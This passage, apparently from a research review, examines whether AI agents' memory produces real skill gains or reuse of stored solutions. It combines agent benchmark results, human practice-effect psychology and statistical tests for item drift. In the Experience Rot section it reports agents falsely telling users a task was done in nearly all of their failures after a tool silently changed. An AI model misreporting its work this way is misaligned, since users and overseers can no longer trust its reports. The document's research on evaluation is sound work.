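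An agent can recall facts from a chat without getting better at a job, so He and colleagues also tested four memory systems on six agent benchmarks. They built each memory from training tasks and froze it before the test. On web tasks, workflows and strategies distilled from past tasks could beat pasted-in records of similar ones. On tasks that require calling software tools, several of the systems did worse than the pasted-in records. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and a larger one might make better use of distilled lessons. But Wei and colleagues saw something similar with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on single-answer questions. It averaged 0.54 without memory, 0.58 with their elaborate ReMem system and 0.59 when shown only similar past tasks and their answers.

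If an agent gains as much from raw records of similar tasks as from distilled lessons, the gain is not evidence that it has worked out anything general enough to transfer to new tasks.

Freezing an agent's memory during a test keeps the agent from using what it learned on one task in the next, but the memory may already contain the answers. Researchers therefore also need test tasks that weren't used to build the memory.

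### Tasks kept out of the memory

Researchers call such tasks held-out tasks. A careful test separates tasks the agent has seen, new tasks closely related to them, and unrelated new tasks. The software agent's score on the same 100 tasks rose from 35% to 50%. Suppose researchers also test it on two new sets of tasks, one from the company's own code and one from unfamiliar code. If the day-1 checkpoint solves 35% of each set and the day-90 agent solves 43% of the first and 36% of the second, about 7 of the original 15 points are specific to the repeated tasks. Another 7 extend to new tasks in the company's code, and only 1 extends to unfamiliar code.

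If the researcher has checked for near-duplicates, an agent's gain on held-out tasks can't come from recalling their exact solutions. The gain alone doesn't show how far it will carry over, because that depends on how different the new tasks are from those the agent has already met.

The Recuris experiment is among the cleaner examples. It uses the retail part of τ²-Bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and succeeds only if it makes the right changes to a shop's database. A second agent read the records of failed attempts at 16 of the 114 tasks and revised the first agent's memory. Another 12 tasks served to check proposed revisions. The researchers then froze each version of the memory and tested it on the remaining 86 tasks, which had played no part in building it.

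With the starting memory, the agent succeeded in 54% of attempts. Eight later versions of the memory raised that rate by 9 to 17 points. A ninth version served as an accidental control because a fault kept the agent from ever using it on the held-out tasks. The rate with that version was 4 points above the starting rate, a difference within the range of chance.

The agent mostly carried over a habit of finishing the job. Agents often agreed a return or an exchange with the customer and then never entered it in the database. Across all 114 tasks, the agent without Recuris made no changes in 42% of the attempts that required one, compared with 16% for the agent with it. A checked list of unfinished goals raised success by 24 points without the stored skills, while the skills without the list added only 2 points, which could be chance. On the held-out tasks, each version's success also rose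 almost exactly in step with the share of required changes that the agent made. The improvement in customer service is real and clearly not a lookup of answers, but it is narrower than "better at customer service" suggests, because it corrects one common way of failing.

There was no clear gain where that kind of failure was scarce. In the airline part of τ²-Bench, Yu and colleagues tested memories on two held-out sets of 25 and 29 tasks, where the agent already succeeded 73% and 81% of the time. Neither gain was distinguishable from zero, although sets this small could hide a moderate effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of command-line tasks with little in common, thirteen attempts to build a shared memory produced no change that passed the system's own checks.

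The retail memory also helped models that were not used to build it. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 18 points and Claude Opus 5 gained 16. These figures cover all 114 tasks, including the 28 used to build and check the memory, so they are weaker evidence of transfer to new tasks than the held-out results. They do show that the memory was not specific to a single model.

The size of the gain depended heavily on the unit of scoring in a test on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks across simulated apps. In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) extracted written guidelines from attempts at the training and development tasks, and gave those guidelines to a GPT-4.1 agent for a separate set of test tasks. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, and a scenario counts as complete only if the agent solves every task in it.

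| Difficulty | Tasks solved, no memory | Tasks solved, with guidelines | Scenarios completed, no memory | Scenarios completed, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.5% | 91.2% | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| Medium | 66.7% | 70.8% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Hard | 54.0% | 58.7% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
| All | 69.6% | 73.2% | 50.0% | 64.3% |

On the hard tier, scenario completion more than doubled while the share of tasks solved rose by less than 5 percentage points. The percentages fit 21 hard scenarios of three tasks each, which would mean the agent solved 37 hard tasks instead of 34 and completed 10 scenarios instead of 4. The guidelines seem to have had less effect on how many tasks the agent could solve than on whether it succeeded or failed on related tasks together. A guideline that suits one task in a scenario probably suits the others, which would produce this pattern. This helps users who need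 the whole job done, but it complicates measurement because item response theory assumes that, at a given ability, success on one item is independent of success on another. Jayaram and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary and give no margins of error, and with so few scenarios, chance could account for part of the jump.

### Transfer between kinds of programming

A stricter design removes every memory that came from the benchmark under test. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on each of six coding benchmarks, letting them search only memories from the other five. The benchmarks range from short programming puzzles to repairs in large projects and the replication of scientific results. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, and two other models gained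 2.6 and 1.8 points.

Kim and colleagues stored the same experience in four forms. GPT-5-mini scored 53.4% with raw records of commands and outputs, 53.8% with extracted workflows, 54.6% with summaries, and 56.0% with general insights that named no particular files. They then had GPT-5 classify what the memory contributed on tasks that the agent solved only with insights. Algorithms accounted for 5.5% of the contribution. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it, making small changes and writing a quick test. In one case, an insight about writing short tests, drawn from a puzzle benchmark, helped the agent repair Django, a large web framework, after it had failed without memory.

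Raw records sometimes hurt performance. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, they lowered GPT-5-mini's success rate from 31.5% to 27.0%. Kim and colleagues describe an agent that followed an old record step by step and ran commands that didn't suit the new task.

This is better evidence of a general gain than a test on new tasks from the same benchmark, because the agent couldn't have saved the test benchmark's solutions or conventions. The gain is much smaller than the largest ones within a single domain. All six benchmarks also involve programming and share tools such as the command line, so the result supports a claim about programming habits. It doesn't show whether those habits would help an agent with legal research or laboratory planning.

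### Streams of tasks and the order they come in

Many tests of memory give the agent a sequence of tasks and let it learn as it goes. Wei and colleagues' benchmark, Evo-Memory, turns ordinary datasets into sequences in which earlier tasks supply information or strategies for later ones, and the agent updates its memory after each task. This design resembles real use, but it makes a task's difficulty depend on its place in the sequence.

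If one program can solve five puzzles, an agent has to write the program for whichever puzzle comes first and only has to run it again for the other four. The same puzzle can therefore be harder or easier depending on its place in the order. Wei and colleagues make the order of easy and hard tasks one of their research questions. An agent that starts with easy tasks may collect sound solutions that help with the hard ones, while an agent that starts with hard tasks may have mostly failures to learn from.

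If researchers run the stream in many random orders, so that each puzzle appears equally often early and late, a rise in success from early to late must come from the accumulated memory rather than from easier puzzles at the end. But reordering alone doesn't show whether the agent has stored answers, programs or strategies, because all three improve later performance.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoAgentBench*, object more broadly to streams because a single average over the stream mixes the quality of what the agent learned with task overlap, task order and retrieval. If an agent gains nothing from its memory, the earlier tasks may have contained nothing useful for the later ones, or the agent may have drawn the wrong lessons or failed to retrieve good ones. A high score may likewise reflect good lessons or merely a large overlap between tasks.

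To fix this, they made sure that every test task had something relevant in the training set without being a copy of anything there. They started with 2,605 tasks from four benchmarks, covering web research, programming puzzles, software repair and office work, and built the training/test split in four steps.

1. Three models attempted the tasks. For each task, a language model compared successful and failed attempts and wrote cards describing reusable procedures, with the conditions under which each one applies.
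2. Three language-model judges compared similar cards from different tasks. If all three agreed that two cards described the same procedure, the cards became candidates for merging, and human experts reviewed every other case. This left 170 distinct procedures.
3. The researchers linked any two tasks that shared at least one sufficiently specific procedure. A shared topic or source was not enough.
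4. An algorithm divided the linked tasks into communities. A task could enter the test set only if it shared a procedure with a training task in its own community.

This gave 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks. Gao and colleagues call the procedures "Abilities", although each is far narrower than the latent ability θ of a statistical model. They tested three automatic ways of learning from the training tasks, and a reference condition in which they gave the agent procedures from their own collection. The table gives the average gain in percentage points over an agent with no stored experience.

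| What the agent receives | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most similar past case (Memento) | −2.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| Distilled strategies (ReasoningBank) | +3.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| One improved prompt for all tasks (GEPA) | +1.2 | +3.5 | +5.7 |
| Reference procedures, matched to the task by the researchers | +7.5 | +10.5 | +5.8 |

The reference procedures helped in all 24 combinations of model, agent software and type of work, while each automatic method made results worse in at least one. At worst, retrieving similar past cases cut success at software repair from 46% to 10%. The training tasks therefore contained useful procedures, but the automatic methods often failed to extract them or to supply them at the right moment. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the researchers used their knowledge of each test task to choose its reference procedures.

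Every test task in the benchmark has related training tasks, and Gao and colleagues favoured tasks with room for improvement. They warn that the gains don't estimate those on a random sample of tasks. The benchmark is good for finding out why a learning method fails, but it has no unrelated tasks to test how far the learning extends.

### Changing a familiar task

Another way to detect stored solutions is to alter a task so that the old solution no longer works, but the task stays about as hard for an agent that hasn't seen it before. An agent that solves the task from scratch should handle the change, while one that repeats its old solution should fail. Gemini-3-Flash failed in this way when its memory of ordinary puzzles kept it from finding solutions that use factorials.

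*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to software tools, using a small calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each came in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. The agent completed a task by itself and then received a similar one. In some runs, the tool had silently changed in between. If the agent then used the old field, the calendar accepted the request, ignored the field and stored an event with no participants.

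When the documentation was complete, newcomers succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change. Agents with experience of the current version always succeeded, but those with experience of the other version succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks. In 347 of their 348 failures, they told the user that the job was done. When the documentation left out what a value meant, newcomers succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with current experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%.

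In a separate test, Xu and colleagues stored the experience in four different forms. The second task referred back to the first, for instance by asking for "my review panel", so an agent with no experience of the first task could rarely complete it. The table shows success rates across six models.

| Where the agent keeps its experience | No earlier task | Tool unchanged | Tool silently changed |
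|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file written by the agent | 7% | 99% | 72% |
| Notes retrieved from that file | 10% | 96% | 76% |
| Skill (a saved script with a note) | 3% | 91% | 61% |

Memory was necessary for these tasks, and it still helped after the change. The agents nearly always remembered the right people or details, but failed because they entered them in the old way. More practice lowered success after a change, from 46% with one earlier task in the conversation to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

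When only the documentation listed the correct fields, new agents and agents with current experience both succeeded every time. But the new agents searched the documentation in every run before they changed anything, while the experienced agents did so in at most 6% of runs. Although the two groups score the same until the tool changes, the task tests whether new agents can find and follow instructions, while it tests whether experienced agents can repeat a call that worked before.

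A failure on an altered task shows that the agent relied on a stored procedure, but the agent may still be able to solve the task afresh. When Xu and colleagues told agents in the request itself to read the documentation, success after a change rose to 99%. Agents that wrote in the old way and then checked the stored result recovered in 94 of 97 cases. The agents could do the work but mostly didn't check whether they needed to. They succeeded 88% of the time after a change when given a history that the researchers had written, which included a step that checks the result, compared with 46% when they relied on their own earlier work. A test with invented memories can therefore badly underestimate how much an agent depends on its real ones. The services were small and changed in only one detail at a time, so the exact rates may not hold for commercial software.

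### From a held-out gain to measurement invariance

A gain on well-separated held-out tasks is good evidence of a wider ability. But measurement invariance must hold for every item, so an average over new tasks can't establish it. The retail memory made a task easier if the agent would otherwise have forgotten to enter a change in the database, and helped less if the task was hard for some other reason. Two agents with the same overall ability, one with this memory and one without, could therefore have different chances of success on the same item, even if neither had seen it before.

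It is hard to tell from average scores on the six coding benchmarks whether memory helped equally on all of them. In the one-parameter model, a rise in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), on every item. GPT-5-mini's gains with insights, converted to log-odds, were roughly 0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. This is only a rough check, because each figure comes from an average over many tasks and three attempts at each. With no more than 100 tasks per benchmark, the gains could reflect a uniform rise of about 0.25 plus chance variation, or memory could have done nothing for one kind of programming and a good deal for another.

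An agent that improves on new tasks may still have an inflated score on the old ones. For example, a software agent may have become better at unfamiliar repairs and also have saved fixes for 20 of the 100 original tasks. Its score on those 100 would then overstate how much it had improved.

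## Does practice change what a test measures in people?

People also change between two sittings of a test, and psychologists have argued for decades about what the second score means. A child first adds 4 and 3 by counting up from 4, and after enough practice remembers that the answer is 7. Counting and remembering earn the same mark. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) gives an influential account of how memory takes over.

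### A race between calculation and memory

Logan assumes that anyone who pays attention to a problem automatically stores it, and automatically recalls whatever earlier encounters with it left behind. Each encounter leaves a separate trace, which Logan calls an instance. When the problem comes up again, the calculation and all the stored instances start at the same moment, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer:

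T = min(A, R₁, R₂, …, R_N)

Here T is the response time, A is the time the calculation takes, and R₁ to R_N are the retrieval times of the N instances. Practice doesn't speed up the calculation or any single retrieval, but it adds instances, so memory wins the race more often. For example, if retrieval times and calculation times follow the same distribution, the calculation wins half the races against one instance, a tenth against nine, and a hundredth against 99.

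The theory predicts that average response time falls along a power function, a + bN⁻ᶜ, where N is the amount of practice, a is the fastest time practice can reach, b is the time practice can remove, and c is the rate of learning. If c = 0.5, for example, four times as much practice halves the time practice can still remove. Psychologists had already found curves of this shape in tasks as different as rolling cigars and proving geometry theorems.

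According to Logan, what people learn in this way is specific to the problems they have practised, so it should transfer poorly to new ones. The calculation need not change, and adults can still add by counting if they have to. But once people can recall the answers, anything that makes the calculation hard, such as doing a second task at the same time, may stop affecting their performance. In the terms used for agents, each repetition raises π_t, the chance of a usable match, for one item and leaves θ unchanged.

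### A switch to memory or faster counting

To watch the change happen in adults, psychologists need arithmetic whose answers nobody has memorized. In alphabet arithmetic, A + 2 = C is true because C comes two letters after A, and participants judge whether such equations are true. Beginners count through the letters, so larger numbers take them longer. Logan and Klapp (1991) trained eight people for 12 days on problems with the numbers 2 to 5. On the first day, each extra letter added 486 milliseconds to the response time. By the last day, it added only 45 milliseconds, which Logan and Klapp considered too fast for counting. They concluded that the participants now remembered the answers.

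In *Bending the Power Law*, Rickard (1997) used a different invented operation. To solve 4 # 17, participants subtracted 4 from 17 to get 13, added 1 to get 14, and added that to 17 to get 31. By about the 60th exposure to each problem, they had switched completely from calculating the answers to recalling them. Their learning was highly specific to the problems they had practised.

Rickard also found that no single power function fitted the whole course of practice, although one did fit within each strategy. This makes sense if the average response time is a mixture,

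average T = p_N·M_N + (1 − p_N)·C_N,

where M_N and C_N are the average times for memory and calculation after N exposures, and p_N is the share of trials on which people use memory. M_N and C_N each follow a smooth curve, but p_N climbs from 0 to 1 in the meantime and bends the average. Rickard saw signs of the same bend in Logan's own alphabet data, where the fitted curve gave times that were too short in the middle of practice and too long near the end. Logan had put the misfit down to participants who invented memory aids for the problems with the number 5.

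Rickard rejects Logan's idea of a race between memory and calculation. He argues that people can carry out only one strategy at a time, so they choose one at the start of each trial. This disagreement matters little to a tester, because on both accounts a practised person ends up answering from memory.

Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues (2020) raise a more serious challenge in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks*. They noticed that participants in Logan and Klapp's data had become quicker at problems with the number 5 than at those with the number 4, which lowered the average time added by each extra letter. Without the fives, each letter still added about 125 milliseconds after 12 days. People recite the alphabet at about that speed, aloud or silently, so the participants could still have been counting.

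Because 12 days may have been too few, Thevenot and colleagues trained 19 students for 25 sessions, presenting each problem 300 times. The students again became unusually quick at the problems with the largest number, but on the remaining problems, response times still rose with the number of letters. The researchers conclude that practice speeds up counting and does not replace it. In *Automatization through Practice*, Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021) add that only 6 of those 19 people, and 7 of 21 in a second experiment, showed the speed-up on the largest number. They think a minority memorised a few conspicuous problems, and averaging made it look as though everyone had switched to memory.

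Both sets of results may be right for their own tasks. Adults can run through a few letters of the alphabet very quickly, so remembering the answer saves them little time. Rickard's problems require three separate steps, so remembering the answer saves a good deal of time. If this explains the difference, repetition alone does not guarantee that people will switch from working out an answer to remembering it, and they are more likely to switch when working it out is slow.

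The dispute is possible only because the researchers recorded response times. The students in Thevenot and colleagues' experiment judged 96% of the equations correctly in the first session and 99% in the last. Those scores would have been much the same whether the students had learned to count faster or had stopped counting.

### How much scores rise on a second test

People who retake an ability test tend to score higher, even though they have usually seen each item only once before. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review by Sommer and Arendasy (2025), reports average gains from several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. People who retake the identical test gain 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations, or about 6 points on an IQ scale. Those who take an alternate form, with different items of equal difficulty, gain 0.22 to 0.23 standard deviations,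 or a little over 3 points.

New test items remove only part of the practice gain, and sometimes hardly any of it. Sommer and Arendasy report that when the alternate items differ only on the surface, people often gain almost as much as they do on an identical test. For example, one form might use the number series 3, 5, 9, 17, in which each number is double the last, minus one, and a second form might use 4, 7, 13, 25. Remembering the first series doesn't give the answer to the second, but a person who found the rule the first time will probably try it again. Item writers call the features that determine an item's difficulty "radicals" and the rest "incidentals", and changing only the incidentals, as in this example, still lets people reuse a method.

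Score gains shrink with repeated testing. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, combined 174 samples totalling 153,185 people and found no further gains after the third test. Individual studies can differ widely from these averages. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, tested 203 people three times and found a gain of about 10 IQ points at each retest, with the largest improvement on memory tasks and the smallest on creativity.

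It also matters whether some people gain more than others. Pallentin and colleagues found no significant differences in how fast people improved overall, so practice would leave their ranking much as it was. However, Sommer and Arendasy cite evidence that people with higher general ability gain more. They attribute this to able people finding more of the items easy, which leaves them spare attention to notice which methods work.

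When someone scores higher on a retest, the second score can be the more accurate one. Scharfen, Blum and Holling (2018), in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, list three kinds of causes for retest gains. The ability itself may have grown, the person may have learned tricks that suit this particular test, or irrelevant obstacles such as anxiety and unfamiliar instructions may interfere less. In the last case, the first score was too low, and practice made the test a better measure of the ability.

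### Higher scores without higher ability

Reeve and Lam (2005) describe what they call the psychometric paradox of practice effects. Scores changed on retesting, but measurement invariance held and estimates of the test-takers' ability stayed the same. This seems impossible under the factor model. If intercepts and loadings are equal on both occasions, the average score can rise only if average ability rises.

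The puzzle goes away if the word "ability" covers two things. Psychologists distinguish the narrow skill that a particular test calls on from general ability, or g, the common factor behind people's tendency to do well on many different mental tests at once. Suppose the narrow skill is

η = 0.8g + s,

where s is the part specific to this kind of test, and suppose the chance of solving an item is σ(η − b). If practice raises s from 0 to 0.4 while g stays at 0, the success rate on an item with b = 0 rises from 50% to 60%. Each item still has the same curve in terms of η, so a check for differential item functioning finds nothing wrong. Yet a tester who reads the whole gain as growth in g would conclude that g had risen by 0.5, when it hadn't moved.

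The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches much of the evidence that Sommer and Arendasy review. Retesting and coaching raise scores without causing differential item functioning, and the gains don't extend to broader abilities. te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007) likewise found that score gains were unrelated to g and did not carry over to other cognitive tests. Passing an invariance check therefore shows that a test's items still measure the same narrow skill. Researchers need other tests to find out whether the general ability has grown.

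### Conflicting evidence from retests

The most troubling result comes from a high-stakes selection procedure. *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests* (Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad, 2007) analysed 941 candidates who took an ability test as part of it. The study compared the same people across two occasions, and first-time candidates with repeaters on a single occasion. The initial test showed no bias. On the retest, the factor behind the scores depended less on g and was more closely associated with memory, and the scores no longer predicted the outcome they were meant to predict. Losing that predictive value would matter to anyone who uses a retest score to choose people or to judge whether a system is safe.

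Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, found no evidence that practice changed what their tests measured. They gave 255 students 24 tests of attention, speed, several kinds of memory, reasoning and spatial ability, then repeated the tests two weeks later. Requiring the factor loadings to be equal on both occasions did not make their model fit significantly worse (p = 0.81). The correlations between the abilities also held steady. The correlation between reasoning and long-term memory, which should have risen if the students had begun to rely on memory in the reasoning tests, was 0.65 the first time and 0.64 the second.

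Practice had only a modest effect on the scores themselves. Fourteen of the 24 tests showed no significant change. Performance improved on some tests, including two attention tests by about 0.4 standard deviations, and got worse on four. The largest drop in accuracy, 0.45 standard deviations, was on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. The students solved the odd-numbered puzzles the first time and the even-numbered ones the second, so the second set may have been harder. The students may also have tried less hard the second time, which Robison and colleagues mention as a general cause of falling scores.

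Robison and colleagues found invariance, but they standardised the scores separately for each occasion, which sets both averages to zero and removes any shift in difficulty. Their result therefore shows metric invariance at most, which isn't enough to compare growth.

Several differences between the two studies could account for their opposite results. The students received $40 a session however well they did, so they had little reason to study between sessions. Candidates competing for a coveted place have more reason to prepare, and may practise sample items or ask others what came up. People also mostly retake a selection test after an unsuccessful first attempt, so repeaters may be more alike in general ability than the first-time candidates were. This alone could weaken the link between their scores and g.

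*Effects of g‐Loading and Time Lag on Retesting in Job Selection* examined tests for mechanical jobs in a real selection setting and found no significant difference in validity on retesting, so high stakes can't be the whole explanation. Scores rose less on the tests that depended most on g.

What test-takers can remember may matter more. Robison and colleagues used new items when they repeated the reasoning and word-memory tests, so remembered answers were no use on the tests where they could have done the most harm. Sommer and Arendasy distinguish retesting itself, which leaves the items' properties intact, from reusing items that test-takers have memorised and passed on. Leaked items become easier and distinguish less well between people of different ability, and success on one is more closely correlated with success on another than ability can explain. Test scores may also become more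 strongly correlated with long-term memory, which is close to what Lievens and colleagues found. If their candidates had somehow learned about specific items, their results would not conflict with those of Robison and colleagues.

The amount of practice may also matter. Robison and colleagues acknowledge that a single earlier exposure is little practice, and that the structure might have shifted after more. Rickard's participants needed dozens of exposures before they stopped calculating.

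A little practice with a type of test seems to raise a narrow skill without changing the test's structure, while knowledge of particular items can make the test partly a measure of memory. The evidence that tests lose predictive value is weaker, since the study of mechanical jobs did not find such a loss.

### Where agents resemble people and where they don't

Like practised people, agents can succeed on a repeated item without using the method that first solved it. The old method can also remain available but unused, as in Logan's theory. This happened with the agents that misused the changed calendar tool until someone told them to read the documentation.

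The finding about alternate forms also applies to benchmark design. In the Game of 24, the numbers are incidentals and the rules are radicals, so new numbers prevent an agent from reusing remembered answers but not from reusing a stored solver. Allowing factorials as well would change a rule, and therefore a radical.

Agents can also show the benign kind of gain. An agent has no test anxiety, as far as anyone knows, but on day 1 it may fail tasks it could otherwise solve because it submits the answer in the wrong format. If its notes correct that, the day-90 score better measures its skill at repairing software.

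The sizes and speeds of human practice effects don't carry over to agents. Rickard's participants needed about 60 exposures to abandon calculation, whereas an agent can save a working program, word for word, after a single success. Human retest gains average less than half a standard deviation and level off by the third test, but GPT-4o used its solver to reach a near-perfect score within one series of puzzles. Human gains shrink as the interval between tests grows, while a stored file stays the same until the agent or its developer changes it. In Logan's theory, recall is automatic, but an agent has to find the right entry and use it, so even a perfect record may not raise its score.

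Candidates who receive leaked test items still have to learn them, but a developer can copy one agent's memory into a thousand others. All of those agents may then show a practice effect on a test that none of them has taken. Human testers can usually find first-time candidates for comparison. For agents, "first-time" has to be defined by what the memory contains, because an agent's test history may not show what it has been given.

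More than 30 years after Logan's paper, psychologists were still disputing whether practised adults count or remember the answer, because they had to infer the method from response times that differed by a few hundred milliseconds. With an agent, a researcher can check the log for a saved program and rerun the test item without it. This works only for memory stored outside the model, because any solution the model absorbed during training stays in its weights when the agent's memory is emptied.

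## How can one tell which test items have changed?

An agent's log can show that it ran a saved program on an item, but not how much easier the program made the item for it than for an equally able agent without the program. Reading every log is also slow when a benchmark has hundreds of items and the memory holds thousands of entries. Psychometricians use statistical tests for differential item functioning (DIF) to pick out the items worth inspecting.

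### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2010), in *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*, distinguish two types of DIF. Uniform DIF is the same size at every level of ability, while non-uniform DIF varies with ability.

A saved login script probably causes nearly uniform DIF. If it lowers an item's difficulty b by 1 for every agent, the log-odds of success rise by the item's discrimination, a, whatever the agent's ability. The tests use log-odds because even this uniform shift looks uneven in percentage points. With a = 1, it raises one agent's success rate from 50% to 73%, but another's from 95% to only 98%.

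A saved answer causes non-uniform DIF because it helps a weak agent a lot but does little for a strong one, which would have solved the item anyway.

### A detection procedure

Suppose a researcher tests 200 agents on the same 100 tasks on day 1 and again on day 90. The results form a table with one row for each agent at each checkpoint and one column for each task. To check whether a task has changed, the researcher must compare agents of equal ability, and therefore needs an estimate of each agent's θ at each checkpoint. That estimate should come from anchor items, which are tasks the researcher has reason to believe haven't changed.

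Many studies match on the total score instead, which distorts the results if many items have changed. Scott and colleagues explain that the estimated shifts then add up to roughly zero across the test, so real DIF in some items makes others appear to shift the opposite way, which they call pseudo-DIF. If saved fixes raise the log-odds of success by 2 on 20 of the 100 tasks and don't affect the rest, the average rise of 0.4 will look like a gain in ability. The 20 tasks will then appear easier by only 1.6, and the 80 unaffected tasks will appear harder by 0.4. Researchers can partly correct this through purification, which means removing the items that show the most DIF from the matching score, matching again and repeating.

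Next, the researcher sorts the agents into bands of similar ability and compares success on the task by checkpoint within each band. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

α = Σ(AₖDₖ / Nₖ) ÷ Σ(BₖCₖ / Nₖ).

In band k, Aₖ and Bₖ are the successes and failures on day 90, Cₖ and Dₖ are the successes and failures on day 1, and Nₖ is the sum of all four. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the two days. The method doesn't require a model of the item's curve, but a single ratio doesn't show whether the shift varies from band to band.

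Logistic regression can reveal it. The researcher fits

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂t + β₃θt,

where p is the chance of success on the task and t is 0 on day 1 and 1 on day 90. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ doesn't, the DIF is uniform. If β₃ differs from zero, the slope of the curve has changed and the DIF is non-uniform. *A Comparative Study of the Bias Correction Methods for Differential Item Functioning* sets this out as three models, the first with θ alone, the second with the checkpoint added and the third with the interaction as well. A likelihood-ratio test compares each model with the one before it:

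G² = 2(ln L_larger − ln L_smaller),

where L is the probability of the observed results under the fitted model. If the added term makes no difference, G² exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Some researchers first test both terms together, with a threshold of 5.99, but Scott and colleagues cite simulations in which two separate tests may do better. Because the same agents appear at both checkpoints, the analysis also has to allow for the pairing, for example with a separate term for each agent.

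Two tests on each of 100 tasks make 200 tests, and at the 5% level about ten of them will be positive by chance even if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.00025 here, which prevents almost all false alarms but misses many real changes. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no greater than kq/m, and flags every result up to that rank. With q = 0.05, no more than about 5% of the flagged results should be false alarms on average.

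A statistically significant result can still be too small to matter, so the researcher should also report its size. Scott and colleagues describe two schemes based on the change in R², which is the extra variation that group membership explains. DIF counts as moderate from 0.13 in one scheme and from 0.035 in the other. The choice of criterion can affect which items are flagged. According to Borsboom, the five analyses of the cognitive screening test agreed on only 9 of the 21 items. For a benchmark, the most informative measure is probably the number of points that an item's change adds to the total score.

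### A stored solution in the data

What such a test would find can be worked out from the formula for an item that an agent can sometimes look up, P = πs + (1 − π)σ(a(θ − b)). For example, an item might have a = 1.5 and b = 1. On day 1 no agent has a stored solution. By day 90 each has a usable match with probability π = 0.8, and the match works with probability s = 0.95.

| Ability θ | Success on day 1 | Success on day 90 | Odds ratio |
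|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

For agents spread evenly from θ = 0 to θ = 3, logistic regression would estimate β₂ near 2.8 and β₃ near −1.0, which means the item's slope has fallen from 1.5 to about 0.5. Mantel–Haenszel, applied to equal numbers of agents at θ = 0, 1 and 2, would give a single odds ratio of about 7. That describes the agents at θ = 1 but doesn't show that the odds ratio falls as θ rises.

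The researcher's chance of noticing the change depends heavily on which agents are tested. With 20 agents at θ = 0, about 4 succeed on day 1 and 16 on day 90, a difference that chance would almost never produce. With 20 agents at θ = 2, about 16 succeed on day 1 and 18 on day 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A laboratory that tests only its strongest agents could therefore miss that a weaker one can now do the task.

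In the population spread over 0, 1 and 2, the average success rate on the item rises by 36 percentage points. On a 100-task benchmark, one such item adds 0.36 points to the score. Twenty of them would add about 7 points, nearly half of the software agent's rise from 35% to 50%.

### Differences that exist without any memory

Several studies in 2026 applied DIF tests to language models, but they compared languages or model families rather than checkpoints. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used 250 school mathematics problems in translation. With 63 problems as anchors and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, it flagged 34% to 63% of the other 187, depending on the language.

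*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compared families of models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. With the Llama family as the reference, 30% of the items showed moderate or large DIF on the Mantel–Haenszel test for the Yi family, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. These models had no memory of earlier tests, so their developers' training choices must have made many questions relatively easy for one family and relatively hard for another.

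Even closely related models can differ in this way. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. Two of the models, both built on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but one was better at putting adjectives in their usual order and the other at deducing the order of three objects. Another pair had nearly equal scores on 250 questions about humorous names, but one did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A and the other about 35 points better when it was C.

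A researcher who compared last year's models with this year's agents would therefore find a lot of DIF unrelated to memory. To isolate the effect of accumulation, the researcher must test the same models at both checkpoints.

The results also depend on which DIF test is used. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) ran three methods on the same data, and their rankings of the items agreed only weakly. Two of the methods had correlations of 0.24 and 0.36 with the third, which compares the items' estimated parameters directly. Mantel–Haenszel produced no result for about 32% of the combinations of item and language, because too few models fell into some of the ability bands. Its usual severity scale also put almost every item in the worst class, because the thresholds are suited to the small effects typical of human tests. Stored solutions can have very large effects, so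 the scale may have the same problem in a study of agents.

### Why one agent is a hard case

These methods need many test-takers. Licensing boards check an item for drift after several hundred candidates have taken it, according to *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations*. Scott and colleagues suggest at least 200 respondents in each group for logistic regression. A company usually has one agent, though it can run that agent as often as it likes.

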